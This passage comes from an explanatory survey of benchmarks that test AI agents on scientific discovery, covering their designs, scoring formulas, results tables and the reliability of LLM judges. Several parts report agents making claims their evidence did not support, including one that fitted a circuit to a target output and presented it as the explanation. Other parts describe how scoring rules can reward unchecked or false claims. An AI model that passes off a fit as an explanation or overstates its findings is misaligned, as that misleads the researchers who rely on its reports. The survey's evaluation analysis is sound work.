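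Noise made GPT-5-mini more likely to find formulas with the wrong form, but had less effect on their predictions. The smallest noise level that Zheng and colleagues tried, 0.0001, cut the model's accuracy by 12 to 16 per cent. Accuracy kept falling as they added more noise, while prediction error stayed fairly stable. The main scores come from noise-free experiments, and *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) also left out noise when it ran newer Gemini models on the benchmark.

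Altered laws can also reveal an agent's mistakes. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes three invented worlds, including one in which force equals mass times velocity. In that world, a cart stops as soon as someone stops pushing it. If a model answers that the cart coasts, it has applied real physics where it doesn't hold. The paper criticises earlier work for treating discovery as a single end-to-end process, which makes such errors harder to locate.

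### Worlds with hidden forces

Wiemann and colleagues have a different objection to NewtonBench. The agent is given the relevant quantities, but identifying them is often the hard part of research. Their benchmark, DiscoverPhysics, has 22 simulated worlds of moving particles, 11 of which they keep private. In one world the force periodically reverses direction. Others contain invisible particles that act like dark matter, three species of particle that interact in different ways, or an extra dimension. Agents learn from the opening prompt that the laws of physics may differ from our own, but get no hint of how.

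The simulator computes a force between each pair of particles, along the line that joins them. The strength of the force can depend on the distance between the particles, their charges and the time. A charge here is any property of a particle that affects the force, as mass does for gravity. A particle can have one charge for the force it produces and another for the force it feels, so two particles can exert forces of different strengths on each other.

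In each round, the agent chooses test particles, with their starting positions, velocities and charges, and the times at which to measure them. It gets back their paths, with about 5 per cent random noise in the positions. It can also propose a law and have a program fit the law's constants to the data so far. When the rounds run out, it submits a short written explanation and a law in Python with up to five adjustable constants.

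A program fits those constants to the data the agent collected, then uses the law to predict the paths of unseen particles. The prediction error is the mean squared distance between the predicted and true positions, divided by the variance of the true paths. An error of 1 is about what an agent would get by always guessing the average position. Claude Opus 4.6, the LLM judge, scores the explanation against a human-written rubric for that world. To pass, the agent needs an error below 0.1 and an explanation score of at least 0.9 out of 1.

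The table shows results from May 2026, with five attempts at each world and default reasoning settings.

| Model | Explanation score | Prediction error | Attempts that passed | Worlds passed at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 2.6% | 9.1% |
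| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.5 passed fewer worlds than Claude Opus 4.7, even though its prediction error was a fifth as large. The gap between their average explanation scores is too small to mean much, since each score has a standard error of 0.03. The two models differ more clearly in how they use extra rounds. With 2, 4 or 8 rounds, GPT-5.5 had lower error and better explanations. Its explanations improved little after 4 rounds, while its predictions kept getting better. Claude improved on both scores throughout and overtook GPT-5.5 on explanation at 16 rounds.

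Wiemann and colleagues infer that GPT-5.5 tends to commit to a law early and then adjust its constants. This fits their review of failed runs, in which GPT-5.5 mostly failed because it never considered the right kind of law, while Claude's failures had more varied causes, including problems with designing experiments and checking its own work. The judge was a Claude model, which could have favoured Claude. But it preferred GPT-5.5's explanations at three of the four round limits, so simple favouritism probably doesn't explain the pattern.

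To measure how much choosing experiments helped, Wiemann and colleagues also ran the agents with starting conditions drawn at random from a grid, while still letting them see the results and propose laws. Claude and GPT-5.5, the two leading models, did better with experiments they had chosen themselves, and Claude gained more. The open-weight models did about as well with random experiments as with their own.

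An agent can outperform random experiments, though, and still waste most of its budget. Murphy's tests include a stricter comparison, in which a language model makes predictions either from experiments it picked itself or from experiments an algorithm picked for their information value. Because the same model makes both sets of predictions, any difference between them comes from the data.

Poorly chosen experiments can make a law impossible to find. In one failed run, the agent took too few measurements over time to notice that the force was changing. Choosing experiments well can also partly make up for noise. In a world with 26 particles, Claude's explanations still scored well with 50 per cent noise, and its logs show that it had recognised the noise and designed experiments to reduce its effect. But in a world with only two particles, both leading models' explanation scores collapsed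 when noise exceeded 20 per cent.

### Real laws and parallel ones

In the second half of SciLaws-Bench, by Huang and colleagues, agents collect data themselves instead of receiving fixed sets of real data. Each of the 118 problems has a parallel world, a simulator that runs on a new variant of a published formula. One variant adds a term to a law of earthquake shaking so that the ground absorbs more of the energy with distance. Huang and colleagues fit each variant's constants to the real data and base its noise on the scatter in that data, reducing the noise where it would hide the signal. The agent starts with no observations and can make a limited number of queries.

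An agent scores 50 for recovering the published formula, 75 if it also finds most of the added terms and 100 for the whole hidden law. GPT-6 averaged 72.5, Claude Opus 5.5 58.7 and GPT-4o-mini 33.5. These averages overstate how much the models discovered, because a model that remembers the published formula can score 50 without learning anything from its experiments. GPT-6 recovered the complete law in 42 per cent of the worlds and GPT-4o-mini in none. For the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how materials absorb light, all fourteen models recovered the published form but none of the added structure.

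Remembering a formula helped agents recover its published form but not the full law. Averaged over the models, agents recovered the published form in 92 per cent of the worlds based on formulas that every model could recall, and in 61 per cent of those based on formulas that none could. They recovered the full law in 12 or 13 per cent of cases in both groups.

The two halves of SciLaws-Bench differ in their laws, how the agent gets its data and the scoring, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of choosing experiments. *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) varies these separately. It includes 20 classical relations and 24 from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, each in an original and an altered version. An agent gets no data, a preset batch of observations, or the chance to choose its own experiments and decide when to stop. To succeed, it must predict every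 hidden test value within a set tolerance and give the exact formula.

With four preset observations, each of the nine models found between 18 and 67 per cent of the original classical laws but none of the altered ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that familiar laws hinder models when the evidence contradicts those laws. A simpler possible explanation is that four observations are enough to confirm a law learned in training but too few to determine an unfamiliar formula.

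Choosing experiments had opposite effects on different models, though the numbers of successes were small. On altered versions of the recent laws, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 7 of 72 runs (9.7 per cent) with four preset observations and in 12 of 72 (16.7 per cent) with its own experiments. GPT-5.6 Terra's successes fell from 6 of 72 (8.3 per cent) to 1 of 72 (1.4 per cent).

Astra could also run more than four experiments when it chose its own. When Zhao and colleagues counted only solutions reached within eight observations, and required accurate predictions but not the exact formula, Astra succeeded in 65.3 per cent of runs with preset data and 30.6 per cent of runs in which it chose the experiments. This comparison disadvantages agents that chose their own experiments, since they had no limit of eight to plan for and counted as unsuccessful if they were still experimenting after eight observations.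 But it suggests that Astra's gain came from running more experiments rather than choosing better ones.

When GPT-5.6 Terra chose its own experiments on SciGame's altered recent laws, its explanations averaged 0.815 out of 1 and its predictions only 0.060. It could describe which inputs mattered and how, but its formulas gave the wrong numbers. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite gap in DiscoverPhysics, where it scored better on prediction than on explanation.

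### Exploring without a question

In all these tests, the agent knows that it is looking for a law. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that have not been told to look for one. The agent explores LongChang, a simulated room where it can push, throw and carry balls and boxes, and build tools such as pendulums and scales. The agent's instructions are to explore freely and report what it learns. Fourteen scenes each contain one altered physical law, and a fifteenth has ordinary physics. In EurekaBench, by comparison, the agent is given the anomaly it has to explain.

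A report counts as a discovery if it states the altered law correctly, including when the law applies, and if the agent's recorded experiments support every claim in the report. GPT-6 Astra achieved this in 7 of its 42 runs (16.7 per cent), and the other eleven models did not achieve it in any run.

The two requirements distinguish agents that gather enough evidence for their claims from those that guess correctly. The evidence supported 97.6 per cent of Astra's reports, but most described only part of the law. In one scene, it correctly reported that some red balls attracted each other, but did not work out how the force depended on distance or whether other red balls behaved the same way. Claude Opus 5 identified the law in 16.7 per cent of its runs, almost as often as Astra, but none of its reports passed the evidence check. It used about 86 turns per run, compared with about 39 for Astra,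 so its reports may have contained more claims, any one of which could make a report fail.

In another scene, a red ball and a blue ball collide, and the red one turns blue and the blue one turns red. Either the balls exchange colours or each flips to the other colour independently. Another red–blue collision would provide 0 bits of information, because both rules predict the same result. Astra instead collided two red balls, which stayed red, and this ruled out flipping.

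In the ordinary room, by contrast, DeepSeek-Flash compared how far a ball travelled on two surfaces after equal pushes and concluded that a grey tile had less friction. But the ball was already moving before each push, so its starting speed could explain the difference. Across all the models, the judge rejected 36.1 per cent of reports from the ordinary room for claiming a false anomaly or an explanation that the evidence didn't support.

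Yang and colleagues then changed one condition at a time for GPT-6 Astra. When they told it that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue about the scene, its discovery rate rose to only 28.6 per cent, so noticing what to investigate was only part of the difficulty. When it couldn't build tools, its rate fell to 4.8 per cent. Raising the limit from 100 to 500 turns didn't help, because Astra still stopped after about 40, sometimes with questions unresolved.

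No person checked the scores. GPT-6.1 Sol judged the reports, and GPT-6 Astra itself reviewed the tools that agents wanted to build. Both come from OpenAI, as does the only model that made a discovery. Human review of a sample of reports would show whether the judge scored the other models' reports too low.

### Experiments on published measurements

Autonomous Science Bench replaces the invented law with laboratory data. Wen and Liu built six campaigns, two each in biology, chemistry and materials science. An agent receives a few measured designs, requests measurements of more designs in batches over three or four rounds, and then submits a program that predicts how good other designs will be. In five campaigns, the simulated laboratory returns measurements from a published study. In the sixth, a model from the original study estimates them.

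The discovery gate scores the designs the agent chose to measure. In the biosensor campaign, the agent can order 30 of 677 variants of a molecular sensor and must find at least 21 that meet the standard. Only 58 variants do, so random choice would find two or three. Agents that passed had a success rate of about 70 per cent in their first batch, whereas those that failed reached that rate only in their last.

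The learning gate tests how well the agent's program ranks designs that it could not order. The score is

NDCG@k = (1/Z) × Σ max(yᵢ − τ, 0) / log₂(i + 1)

The sum runs over the program's top k designs. yᵢ is the true quality of the design in place i, τ is a baseline below which a design adds nothing to the score, and Z is the sum for a perfect ranking, so the best possible score is 1. A good design counts in full in first place, half as much in third and less than a quarter as much in twentieth.

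Both gates are needed because a method can pass one and fail the other. Wen and Liu found a rule that picks enough good biosensors without using any of its measurements, but it fails the learning gate. In the campaign on catalysts that make propylene from carbon dioxide, the original study's method for choosing experiments passes the learning gate but finds too few good catalysts.

In late 2026, ten agents each attempted every campaign three times, and they passed both gates in 51 of the 180 trials. GPT-6 Astra passed both in 72 per cent of its trials and Claude Opus 5.5 in 67 per cent. The table breaks down the trials by campaign.

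| Campaign | Passed both gates | Failed discovery only | Failed learning only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-cutting enzymes | 8 | 5 | 0 | 17 |
| Biosensors | 7 | 14 | 0 | 9 |
| Propylene catalysts | 6 | 1 | 19 | 4 |
| Suzuki reactions | 12 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Oxygen catalysts | 13 | 0 | 13 | 4 |
| Magnetic alloys | 5 | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| All | 51 | 29 | 34 | 66 |

Agents succeeded 7 times out of 30 on the biosensor campaign and 6 out of 30 on the propylene campaign, but they failed for opposite reasons. Agents that failed on biosensors had often learned to rank unseen variants but had not found enough good ones within the budget. On propylene, most of those that failed had found enough good catalysts but could not predict which others would work.

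Agents show the same split. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed the learning gate in 11 of 18 trials and the discovery gate in only 5, while GPT-5.6 Luna passed learning in 6 and discovery in 11. Luna's overall success rate was higher, at 28 per cent to Sonnet's 11, but a laboratory that wanted a model to rank untested designs would probably do better with Sonnet. On the enzyme campaign, Sonnet's ranking was second only to GPT-6 Astra's. Sonnet also found 195 good enzymes, more than the 190 required, but it failed discovery because it had used much of its budget on near-duplicates, and the enzymes came from only 142 families instead of the required 175.

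Eighteen trials per agent are too few for precise comparisons. The set-ups also differed, with Sonnet running in Claude Code at high reasoning effort and Luna in OpenAI's Codex at maximum effort. Some of the difference in results may come from the scaffolds or effort settings rather than the models.

### What a known answer costs

Autonomous Science Bench doesn't use invented laws, so it lacks their main advantage, which is that the makers know the right answer. An agent can pass both of its gates without proposing any law, because "learning" in this benchmark means ranking designs correctly. The data are also public, so a model may have been trained on some of them.

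Simulations, however, leave out much of what makes experiments difficult. SciGame has no measurement noise, which Zhao and colleagues list as a limitation. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that DiscoverPhysics has no faulty instruments, only a small amount of random noise. An agent can reduce random noise by averaging repeated measurements. If each reading has a random error of 5 per cent, the average of 25 readings has an error of about 1 per cent. But averaging does not correct a scale that reads 5 per cent too heavy. The agent will discover that fault only if it suspects the scale and weighs something of known mass.

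Published measurements may contain such faults, but an agent that receives replayed measurements can't look for faults in the usual ways. In Autonomous Science Bench, an agent can't check a suspicious result by ordering the same design again, and it can't recalibrate an instrument or try a different one.

Much of this loss is avoidable. Benchmark makers could put a miscalibrated scale or a failing sensor into a simulated laboratory and still know the true law. The parallel worlds of SciLaws-Bench already take their noise from real data. But a simulator can't provide a question whose answer nobody knows. LongChang lets the agent choose what to investigate, but its judge still compares the report with a law that the makers wrote down. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that scoring exploration without an established answer will need further research.

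## Scoring open-ended scientific insights

Real data, unlike a simulated world such as LongChang, rarely contain a single hidden law, and two scientists who study the same dataset may learn different things. Benchmark makers have tried three ways to score what an agent learns from such data: checking whether it recovers the findings of a published study, whether its explanation answers a list of questions written with experts, or whether it has good evidence for its own claims. All three can misjudge both good and bad answers.

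### Recovering the findings of a study

For *HEUREKABENCH*, Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić (2026) built questions from studies of gene activity in single cells, starting with 22 papers from *Nature* and *Cell* journals. GPT-4o extracted ten candidate findings from each paper, and Claude Sonnet 4 used the published code to write a program that should reproduce each finding. Human reviewers ran these programs and kept a finding only if the output matched the paper. This left 41 findings from 13 papers, fewer than one in five of the candidates. A language model turned these into 50 open questions, such as how the activity of certain immune-signalling genes changes in ageing muscle. The team removed questions that models could answer from their training alone.

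The judge, GPT-4o, splits the agent's answer and the reference answer into small facts and gives a mark from 1 to 5. An agent gets a 5 only if its answer includes every fact in the reference and contradicts none of them. Extra findings don't lower the mark unless they conflict with the reference. Biomni, a biology agent, averaged 2.58 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.08 with GPT-OSS-120B, both models from 2025. The scale starts at 1, so 2.58 is only about two-fifths of the way to a perfect score. Adding a second model to criticise the finished analysis raised the GPT-OSS average to 2.40, but having it criticise the initial plan lowered the average to 1.92.

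*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses machine-learning papers so that the agent can run the experiments itself. For each of 30 papers on how language models behave, the agent gets a broad question and the datasets, but not the experimental design or the conclusion. One question is how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information is in a long text. The published answer is that accuracy is highest when the information is at the start or end and lowest when it is in the middle.

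GPT-5.2 splits the agent's conclusion and the paper's result into single claims and looks for matches between them. The score is F1 over these claims, which combines precision and recall as in DiscoveryBench. In August 2025, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 46.7 out of 100, and Codex with GPT-5 averaged 41.9. On ten extra tasks about computer vision and neural networks, the three agents tested had averages from 13.3 to 30.2.

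Agents did worst when the finding depended on a careful control. One paper tested whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs for patients of some races. The researchers removed every sign of race from the clinical notes, then added back a single label and compared the predictions. All the agents skipped the removal and added labels to notes that still contained other clues to race. Two agents scored zero on all three attempts, and none averaged more than 34.2.

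Counting claims in this way can penalise an agent for reporting additional correct findings. For example, a published study of the fertiliser plots might make three claims: yield rises with dose, levels off at high doses, and rises with rainfall. An agent reports the first two. It also reports, correctly, that yields are equally scattered at every dose and that the plateau begins at the same dose in wet and dry seasons. Its precision is one half and its recall two thirds, for an F1 of 57. Without the two extra findings, its F1 would be 80. HeurekaBench would neither deduct marks nor give credit for them.

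To measure how often this happens, Wang and colleagues sorted the agents' unmatched claims and found that only 4.5 to 10.9 per cent were plausible alternatives. Most contradicted the paper or were irrelevant to the question. This is reassuring about the agents of 2025, but it depends on the papers being right, because a claim that contradicts a mistaken paper may be true. The share of plausible alternatives was slightly higher for stronger models, so the problem may grow as models improve.

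The judge can also make the opposite mistake and reward an agent that hasn't done the analysis. Because the judge marks only the final answer, an agent can get a 5 by reproducing the muscle study's findings from its training, without opening the data. Panigrahi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and chose recent papers to make recall less likely, but newer models may have been trained on them.

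Wang and colleagues compared tasks based on papers from before and after each model's training cutoff. They found that, among tasks of similar difficulty, models did not consistently do better on those based on older papers. This is weak evidence, since some groups contained only one or two tasks.

### Questions that an explanation should answer

For EurekaBench, Geng and colleagues worked with ten scientists to choose 26 problems that researchers have only partly solved. They do not require the agent to match a complete answer. Ten of the problems are in neuroscience, seven in astrophysics, three each in plasma physics and computer science, two in geophysics and one in chemistry.

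Each problem starts with a puzzling observation. In one, two models of the plasma in ARC, a fusion reactor design, agree on how well the plasma holds its energy but differ by a factor of two on how much power it produces. The agent runs experiments on a simulator or, in some fields, selects from existing simulations. It then submits a written explanation, a program that uses the explanation to make predictions, and a log of its experiments. The agent is told that an independent researcher will look for new insights in the submission, so predictions alone are not enough.

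The scoring has three parts:

1. **Constraint tests.** Judges check whether the explanation contradicts basic assumptions of the field. For the fertiliser plots, one constraint might be that yields can't be negative. The polynomial that predicts minus 6.5 tonnes at 400 kilograms would fail.
2. **Predictive accuracy.** The agent's program runs on held-out data. Each prediction criterion gives a score between 0 and 1, and the result is their average.
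3. **Insight score.** The experts helped write 306 yes-or-no questions about what a perfect explanation would establish. The insight score is the share for which the judge answers yes. The nine questions about Antarctic ice shelves cover, for example, why ice deforms differently when it is squeezed and when it is stretched.

Two LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, separately decide whether the agent's explanation leads to the insight. They can run their own experiments on the same simulator but may not change the explanation. To answer yes, a judge must show each step from the explanation to the insight. Neither the agent's assertion nor the judge's background knowledge counts as evidence.

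A conditioned score combines the three parts:

conditioned score = (P + I) / (n_P + n_I) if the explanation passes every constraint test, and 0 otherwise

P is the sum of the prediction scores, I is the number of questions answered yes, and n_P and n_I are the numbers of prediction criteria and questions. Suppose an agent scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on a task's three prediction criteria, and the judge answers yes to four of the task's twelve questions. Predictive accuracy is 80 per cent and the insight score is 33 per cent. The conditioned score is (2.4 + 4)/15, or 43 per cent, which is much closer to the insight score because there are four times as many questions as prediction criteria. The final score averages the two judges' scores, so if only one of them finds a broken constraint, it falls from 43 per cent to about 21 per cent.

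### Accurate predictions with few insights

The results are from late 2026, and every model ran at its maximum reasoning effort. Claude models ran in Claude Code, GPT models in Codex, and the other two in OpenHands. The last column counts problems on which at least one judge found a broken constraint.

| Agent | Conditioned score | Predictive accuracy | Insight score | Problems with a broken constraint |
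|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.8% | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.7% | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.3% | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.4% | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.4% | 42.7% | 26.9% | 16 of 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14.6% | 29.9% | 24.4% | 15 of 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.9% | 28.8% | 25.2% | 16 of 26 |
| Human reference | 63.7% | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

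GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 nearly match the human reference on predictive accuracy, at 47.4 against 48.8 per cent. On insight, Astra scores 29.4 per cent and Fable 42.4, compared with 69.7 for the human reference. Despite this 13-point gap between the models, Astra's conditioned score is almost as high as Fable's, largely because Astra broke constraints on fewer problems.

Agents' predictive performance was only weakly related to their insight scores. When Geng and colleagues compared pairs of agents on the same problem, the agent with the better predictions had the lower insight score in 39.9 per cent of pairs. This would happen in about half of pairs if the two measures were unrelated. In astrophysics, five agents had average accuracies within three points of one another, but their insight scores ranged from 33.6 to 63.4 per cent.

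Experts who read the logs of Fable and Astra saw several reasons for the gap. In a task on how worms forage, an agent adjusted the strength of connections between nerve cells until the output matched a target, then presented the tuned circuit as the explanation. On the ARC problem, Fable suspected that one result was a numerical artefact caused by a minimum value in the simulator, but it never lowered that minimum to check. Astra measured how different plasma models respond to changes in temperature and density, but did not investigate whether a different kind of turbulence would produce more power.

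Agents can find more insights if they are told which ones the judges look for. Geng and colleagues gave Fable the insight questions in advance on two problems. The insight part of its conditioned score rose by 32.5 percentage points on a problem about worm nerve cells and by 15.8 on the ARC problem. A general reminder that a good explanation should open up new research raised it by only 10.0 and 7.9 points. The sizes of these gains are uncertain because the test covered one model and two problems, but the gains suggest that Fable could investigate many of the questions and didn't do so unprompted.

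Whether this excuses the agent depends on what the benchmark is for. A scientist facing a new phenomenon has no list of questions, and working out what to ask is a large part of research. But a laboratory that already knows its questions could put them in the prompt, and would probably get much more from the agent than its insight score suggests.

### Is the human score a fair comparison?

The human reference is the current state of published or ongoing research on each problem. Nobody asked a scientist to solve the tasks under the agents' conditions, and the comparison favours humans in three ways.

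Some of the questions are based on human scientists' findings. The human explanation should answer yes to most of these, because they were written from it. Other questions come from problems that the source studies left open and from the experts' own ideas, which is presumably why the human reference scores 69.7 per cent and not 100. Geng and colleagues do not break the score down by question source. If half the questions came from human findings and the human explanations answered all of these, they must have answered about 39 per cent of the rest. If a quarter did, the figure would be about 60 per cent. Fable's 42.4 per cent is an average over all the questions, so its score on the open ones alone could be higher or lower. Reporting scores for the two groups separately would remove much of this uncertainty.

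Experts helped choose the constraints, which are the assumptions an explanation must satisfy, so research in their own fields is likely to satisfy them. The human record of no failures in 26 problems is therefore weak evidence that the constraints are easy to satisfy.

The agents also had far less time. Each run was limited to four hours, one graphics processor and 1,000 iterations, while the human explanations come from research projects that normally take months or years. The agents made between 55 and 206 calls per problem on average, so the iteration limit probably didn't hold them back, though the time limit might have.

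The agents may have the advantage of having read the source papers in training, although the benchmark blocked those papers during web searches. They nearly caught up on predictive accuracy within the same four hours, and those scores don't depend on the list of questions. So a shortage of time can't fully explain their low insight scores, unless insight takes longer than prediction.

The table is good evidence that these agents didn't reproduce, in four-hour runs, the understanding scientists have built up of these problems. It can't show how an agent compares with a scientist who has an afternoon and the same simulator.

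### Errors that a list of questions allows

The flexible curve from the fertiliser example relies on the untested assumption that the plateau begins at the same dose in wet and dry seasons. If an insight question covers this, a judge who follows the reasoning from the curve to the conclusion, and confirms the conclusion on the simulator, could well answer yes. The agent then gets credit for an assumption that it didn't test but that happened to be true.

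Geng and colleagues ran a separate evaluation in which the judges had no simulator and gave credit only for insights that the agent had stated and tested with an experiment run for that purpose. Fable scored 22.7 per cent, down from 42.4 per cent in the main evaluation. The separate evaluation was also stricter in other ways, since one explanation could earn only one yes. Even so, much of Fable's main score seems to come from insights that the judges inferred from its explanation and that Fable itself had not established.

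That isn't necessarily a fault, because a theory deserves some credit for what others can do with it. Newton's laws, for example, had consequences that Newton never worked out. But it means the insight score measures what a capable judge can do with the agent's explanation, so the same submission might score higher with a better judge.

A different agent might discover that each additional 35 kilograms of fertiliser halves the yield still to be gained. This is true under the hidden rule and describes the curve more deeply than "yield levels off", but the agent gets no credit if no question covers it. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their questions capture only part of what someone could learn from each problem, and suggest having experts assess other findings.

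The constraint tests could cause a more serious error. Some important discoveries show that an accepted assumption is false, and an agent that made one would score zero on the whole problem. The tests are still useful, because today's agents are far more likely to break a basic assumption by mistake. An expert could review the few cases in which an agent knowingly rejects an assumption and gives evidence against it.

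An agent can also lose by being honest about a poorly specified task. In a problem about how worms navigate, agents had to explain two signals for turning and steering, but the simulator returned voltages and calcium levels. Astra reported that nothing defined how to derive the signals from these measurements, asked for clarification and declined to claim a mechanism. Fable picked cells to represent the two signals and based an explanation on them. The experts criticised both submissions, but only Fable's contained a mechanism from which judges could derive insights.

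### Grading the evidence for the agent's own claim

Under *TruthInsightBench*, Astra's refusal could have earned points, because a well-supported null result counts as much as a positive finding. The benchmark's 40 tasks use data from 40 studies published between 2018 and 2024, most of them in *Nature Communications*. The agent gets the data and a neutral research goal, and decides what to claim. An LLM judge then gives each claim zero, half or full marks on each of 29 items. The table groups these items into six qualities and shows the share of available points that four scaffolds earned in 2026.

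| Quality | Items | Points | Share of points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable evidence: the claim follows from analyses that the agent really ran | 8 | 45 | 78–81% |
| Robustness: the result survives other samples, methods and random seeds | 5 | 15 | 9–14% |
| Controls: simple baselines, data with no signal, and rival explanations | 5 | 15 | 11–16% |
| Confirmation on independent data | 4 | 10 | 0–0.4% |
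| Novelty compared with earlier literature | 2 | 10 | 83–87% |
| Falsifiability: what future result would overturn the claim | 5 | 5 | 29–33% |

Only completed work earns points, except on the items about future tests. For example, an agent earns points for shuffling the doses among the plots as a control, but not for recommending it.

The judge merges claims that repeat each other, and the benchmark then calculates a score for the task:

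task score = 0.6 × S₁ + 0.2 × S₂ + breadth bonus + match bonus − error penalty

S₁ and S₂ are the scores of the agent's two best claims, each out of 100. The breadth bonus gives 4 points for the first claim that scores at least 40 and 2 points for each of the next three. The match bonus gives up to 5 points for each of two hidden findings from the source study. The penalty is 5 points for each claim that clearly contradicts the agent's own results or a recalculation of them, up to a total of 10 points. The total can't go below 0 or above 100.

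The four scaffolds, Claude Code, OpenScience, Codex and DeepSeek Harness, scored between 58.4 and 60.3, but an agent can come close to that without checking anything. Suppose an agent makes four new claims, documents them perfectly, and scores zero for robustness, controls, independent data and falsifiability. Each claim gets 45 points for evidence and 10 for novelty. The task score is 0.8 × 55 plus a breadth bonus of 10, or 54, and matching the hidden findings could raise it to 64. The real scaffolds look much like this hypothetical agent. Their two best claims contributed about 44 of a possible 80 points, the same as two 55-point claims would.

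An agent that puts all its effort into testing one claim thoroughly might earn 90 points for it. Without a second claim, its task score is 0.6 × 90 plus a breadth bonus of 4, or 58. If the claim also matches a hidden finding, the score is 63. One thoroughly tested claim therefore scores about the same as four unchecked ones. The designers chose the weights to put quality first, but the many points available for traceable evidence and the credit for a second claim partly undermine that aim.

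The rules can also reward a false claim. In one chemistry task, curves of how long electrons take to leave a molecule contain sharp spikes that look like a new physical resonance. The spikes could instead come from the method used to interpolate between data points, and trying another method would help to distinguish the two explanations. An agent that reports a resonance without checking can still earn most of the points for traceable evidence, because the spikes are in its output. It can also earn the novelty points, because no one has reported this resonance before. The error penalty may not apply, because the agent's results don't contradict its claim. The four scaffolds scored between 50.9 and 59.9 on this task.

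### What the low scores for controls show

*TruthInsightBench* shows that DeepSeek-V4-Flash rarely ran controls when its thinking mode was disabled, and that changing the scaffold made little difference. The experiment is too narrow to support the paper's conclusion that for current agents "genuine scientific discovery remains out of reach", because all four scaffolds ran this one model and attempted each task only once. The model also had the lowest insight score of the seven tested in EurekaBench, even at maximum reasoning effort.

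Stronger models sometimes run good controls. In one EurekaBench task, Astra used a simulator of the human brain to study how people predict speech. It made two 40-second sounds that were identical for the first 25 seconds. The simulated responses already differed within the first ten seconds, so the simulator was using later sound to calculate earlier activity. Astra pointed out that this didn't show a brain anticipating anything, though without the control the effect could easily have been mistaken for prediction. The experts' examples can't be used to estimate how often agents run such controls, but they are enough to show that the low rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash don't generalize to every agent.

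The near-zero score for independent data is partly due to the tasks. Some provide only one block of data, leaving nothing to hold back for a later test. Half of the ten points also require proof that the agent set its criteria before it saw the new results, or that it kept discovery and validation separate. Both are hard to prove when the agent has all the data from the start. The makers plan tasks that release the second set of data only after the agent has recorded its claim.

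The agents also weren't shown the scoring items. Fable's insight score rose when it was given EurekaBench's questions, and asking for controls and robustness checks in the prompt might similarly raise these scores. Running the benchmark with such a prompt would help distinguish models that can't design a control from those that can but don't unless asked.

### How reliable the judges are

All these scores depend on LLM judges, and the evidence that the judges are reliable is strongest for their simplest task, marking answers against a reference. Panigrahi and colleagues asked 11 researchers who work with single-cell data to mark 25 answers this way. GPT-4o's mark was within one point of the median human mark for 24 of them. One point is a wide margin, a quarter of the scale, but GPT-4o's marks also ranked the answers in nearly the same order as the median human marks, with a correlation of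 0.90. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used as judges, ranked the top three models in the same order as GPT-4o did.

Wang and colleagues compared their automatic scoring with human judgement on a third of the reference cases and found a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.86. The lower recall suggests that the scoring misses correct claims more often than it accepts wrong ones, so agents may have done slightly better than their scores indicate. Like the checks on DiscoveryBench's match score, this comparison shows that a judge can compare two texts, but not that it can recognise a good insight without a reference.

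EurekaBench's judges have a harder job, because they must work out what follows from an unfamiliar explanation. They may accept a confident statement without checking that it follows. Experts who reviewed some submissions thought certain verdicts were too generous. The fusion expert rated Fable's work on the ARC problem above the other submissions they had reviewed, but closer to a master's student's work than a researcher's. These were overall impressions of selected submissions, so we can't calculate an error rate from them. The true gap between agents and the human reference is wider than the table shows if the judges were generous only to agents, but it may not be if they were equally generous to the human explanations.

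One of the judges, Claude Opus 4.8, also took part as an agent and had an insight score of 26.9 per cent, far below that of Fable, whose work it was judging. The judge's task is easier than the agent's because the judge sees the question, but a judge can still miss reasoning that it couldn't have produced. Judges may also favour models from their own company. Averaging the scores of a Claude judge and a GPT judge should offset some of this bias between Claude and GPT agents, but it wouldn't help DeepSeek or Kimi.

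*TruthInsightBench* has checked its judge the least. A compressed version of GLM-5.1, with thinking mode disabled, made about 21,000 decisions on 724 claims. *TruthInsightBench* plans to compare these decisions with verdicts from humans or a second judge, but has not yet done so. Using the same judge throughout makes the scaffolds easier to compare, but if the judge regularly misses controls in an agent's files, all four scaffolds will appear to lack them.

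Benchmark makers could measure such errors without having an expert check every claim. They could plant a known fault in a sound report, such as a resonance that vanishes under another smoothing method, and count how often the judge still gives credit. They could also add a proper control to a report that lacks one and see whether the score rises. Experts could then focus on the claims that don't resemble any planted fault.

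## How the realism of tasks is assessed

Ecological validity is the degree to which a test's tasks and conditions resemble the real work they represent. A benchmark with sound reference answers and a reliable judge can still lack it. Ecological validity matters most when someone uses a score to estimate how an agent would perform in a laboratory.

### Ecological validity and its relatives

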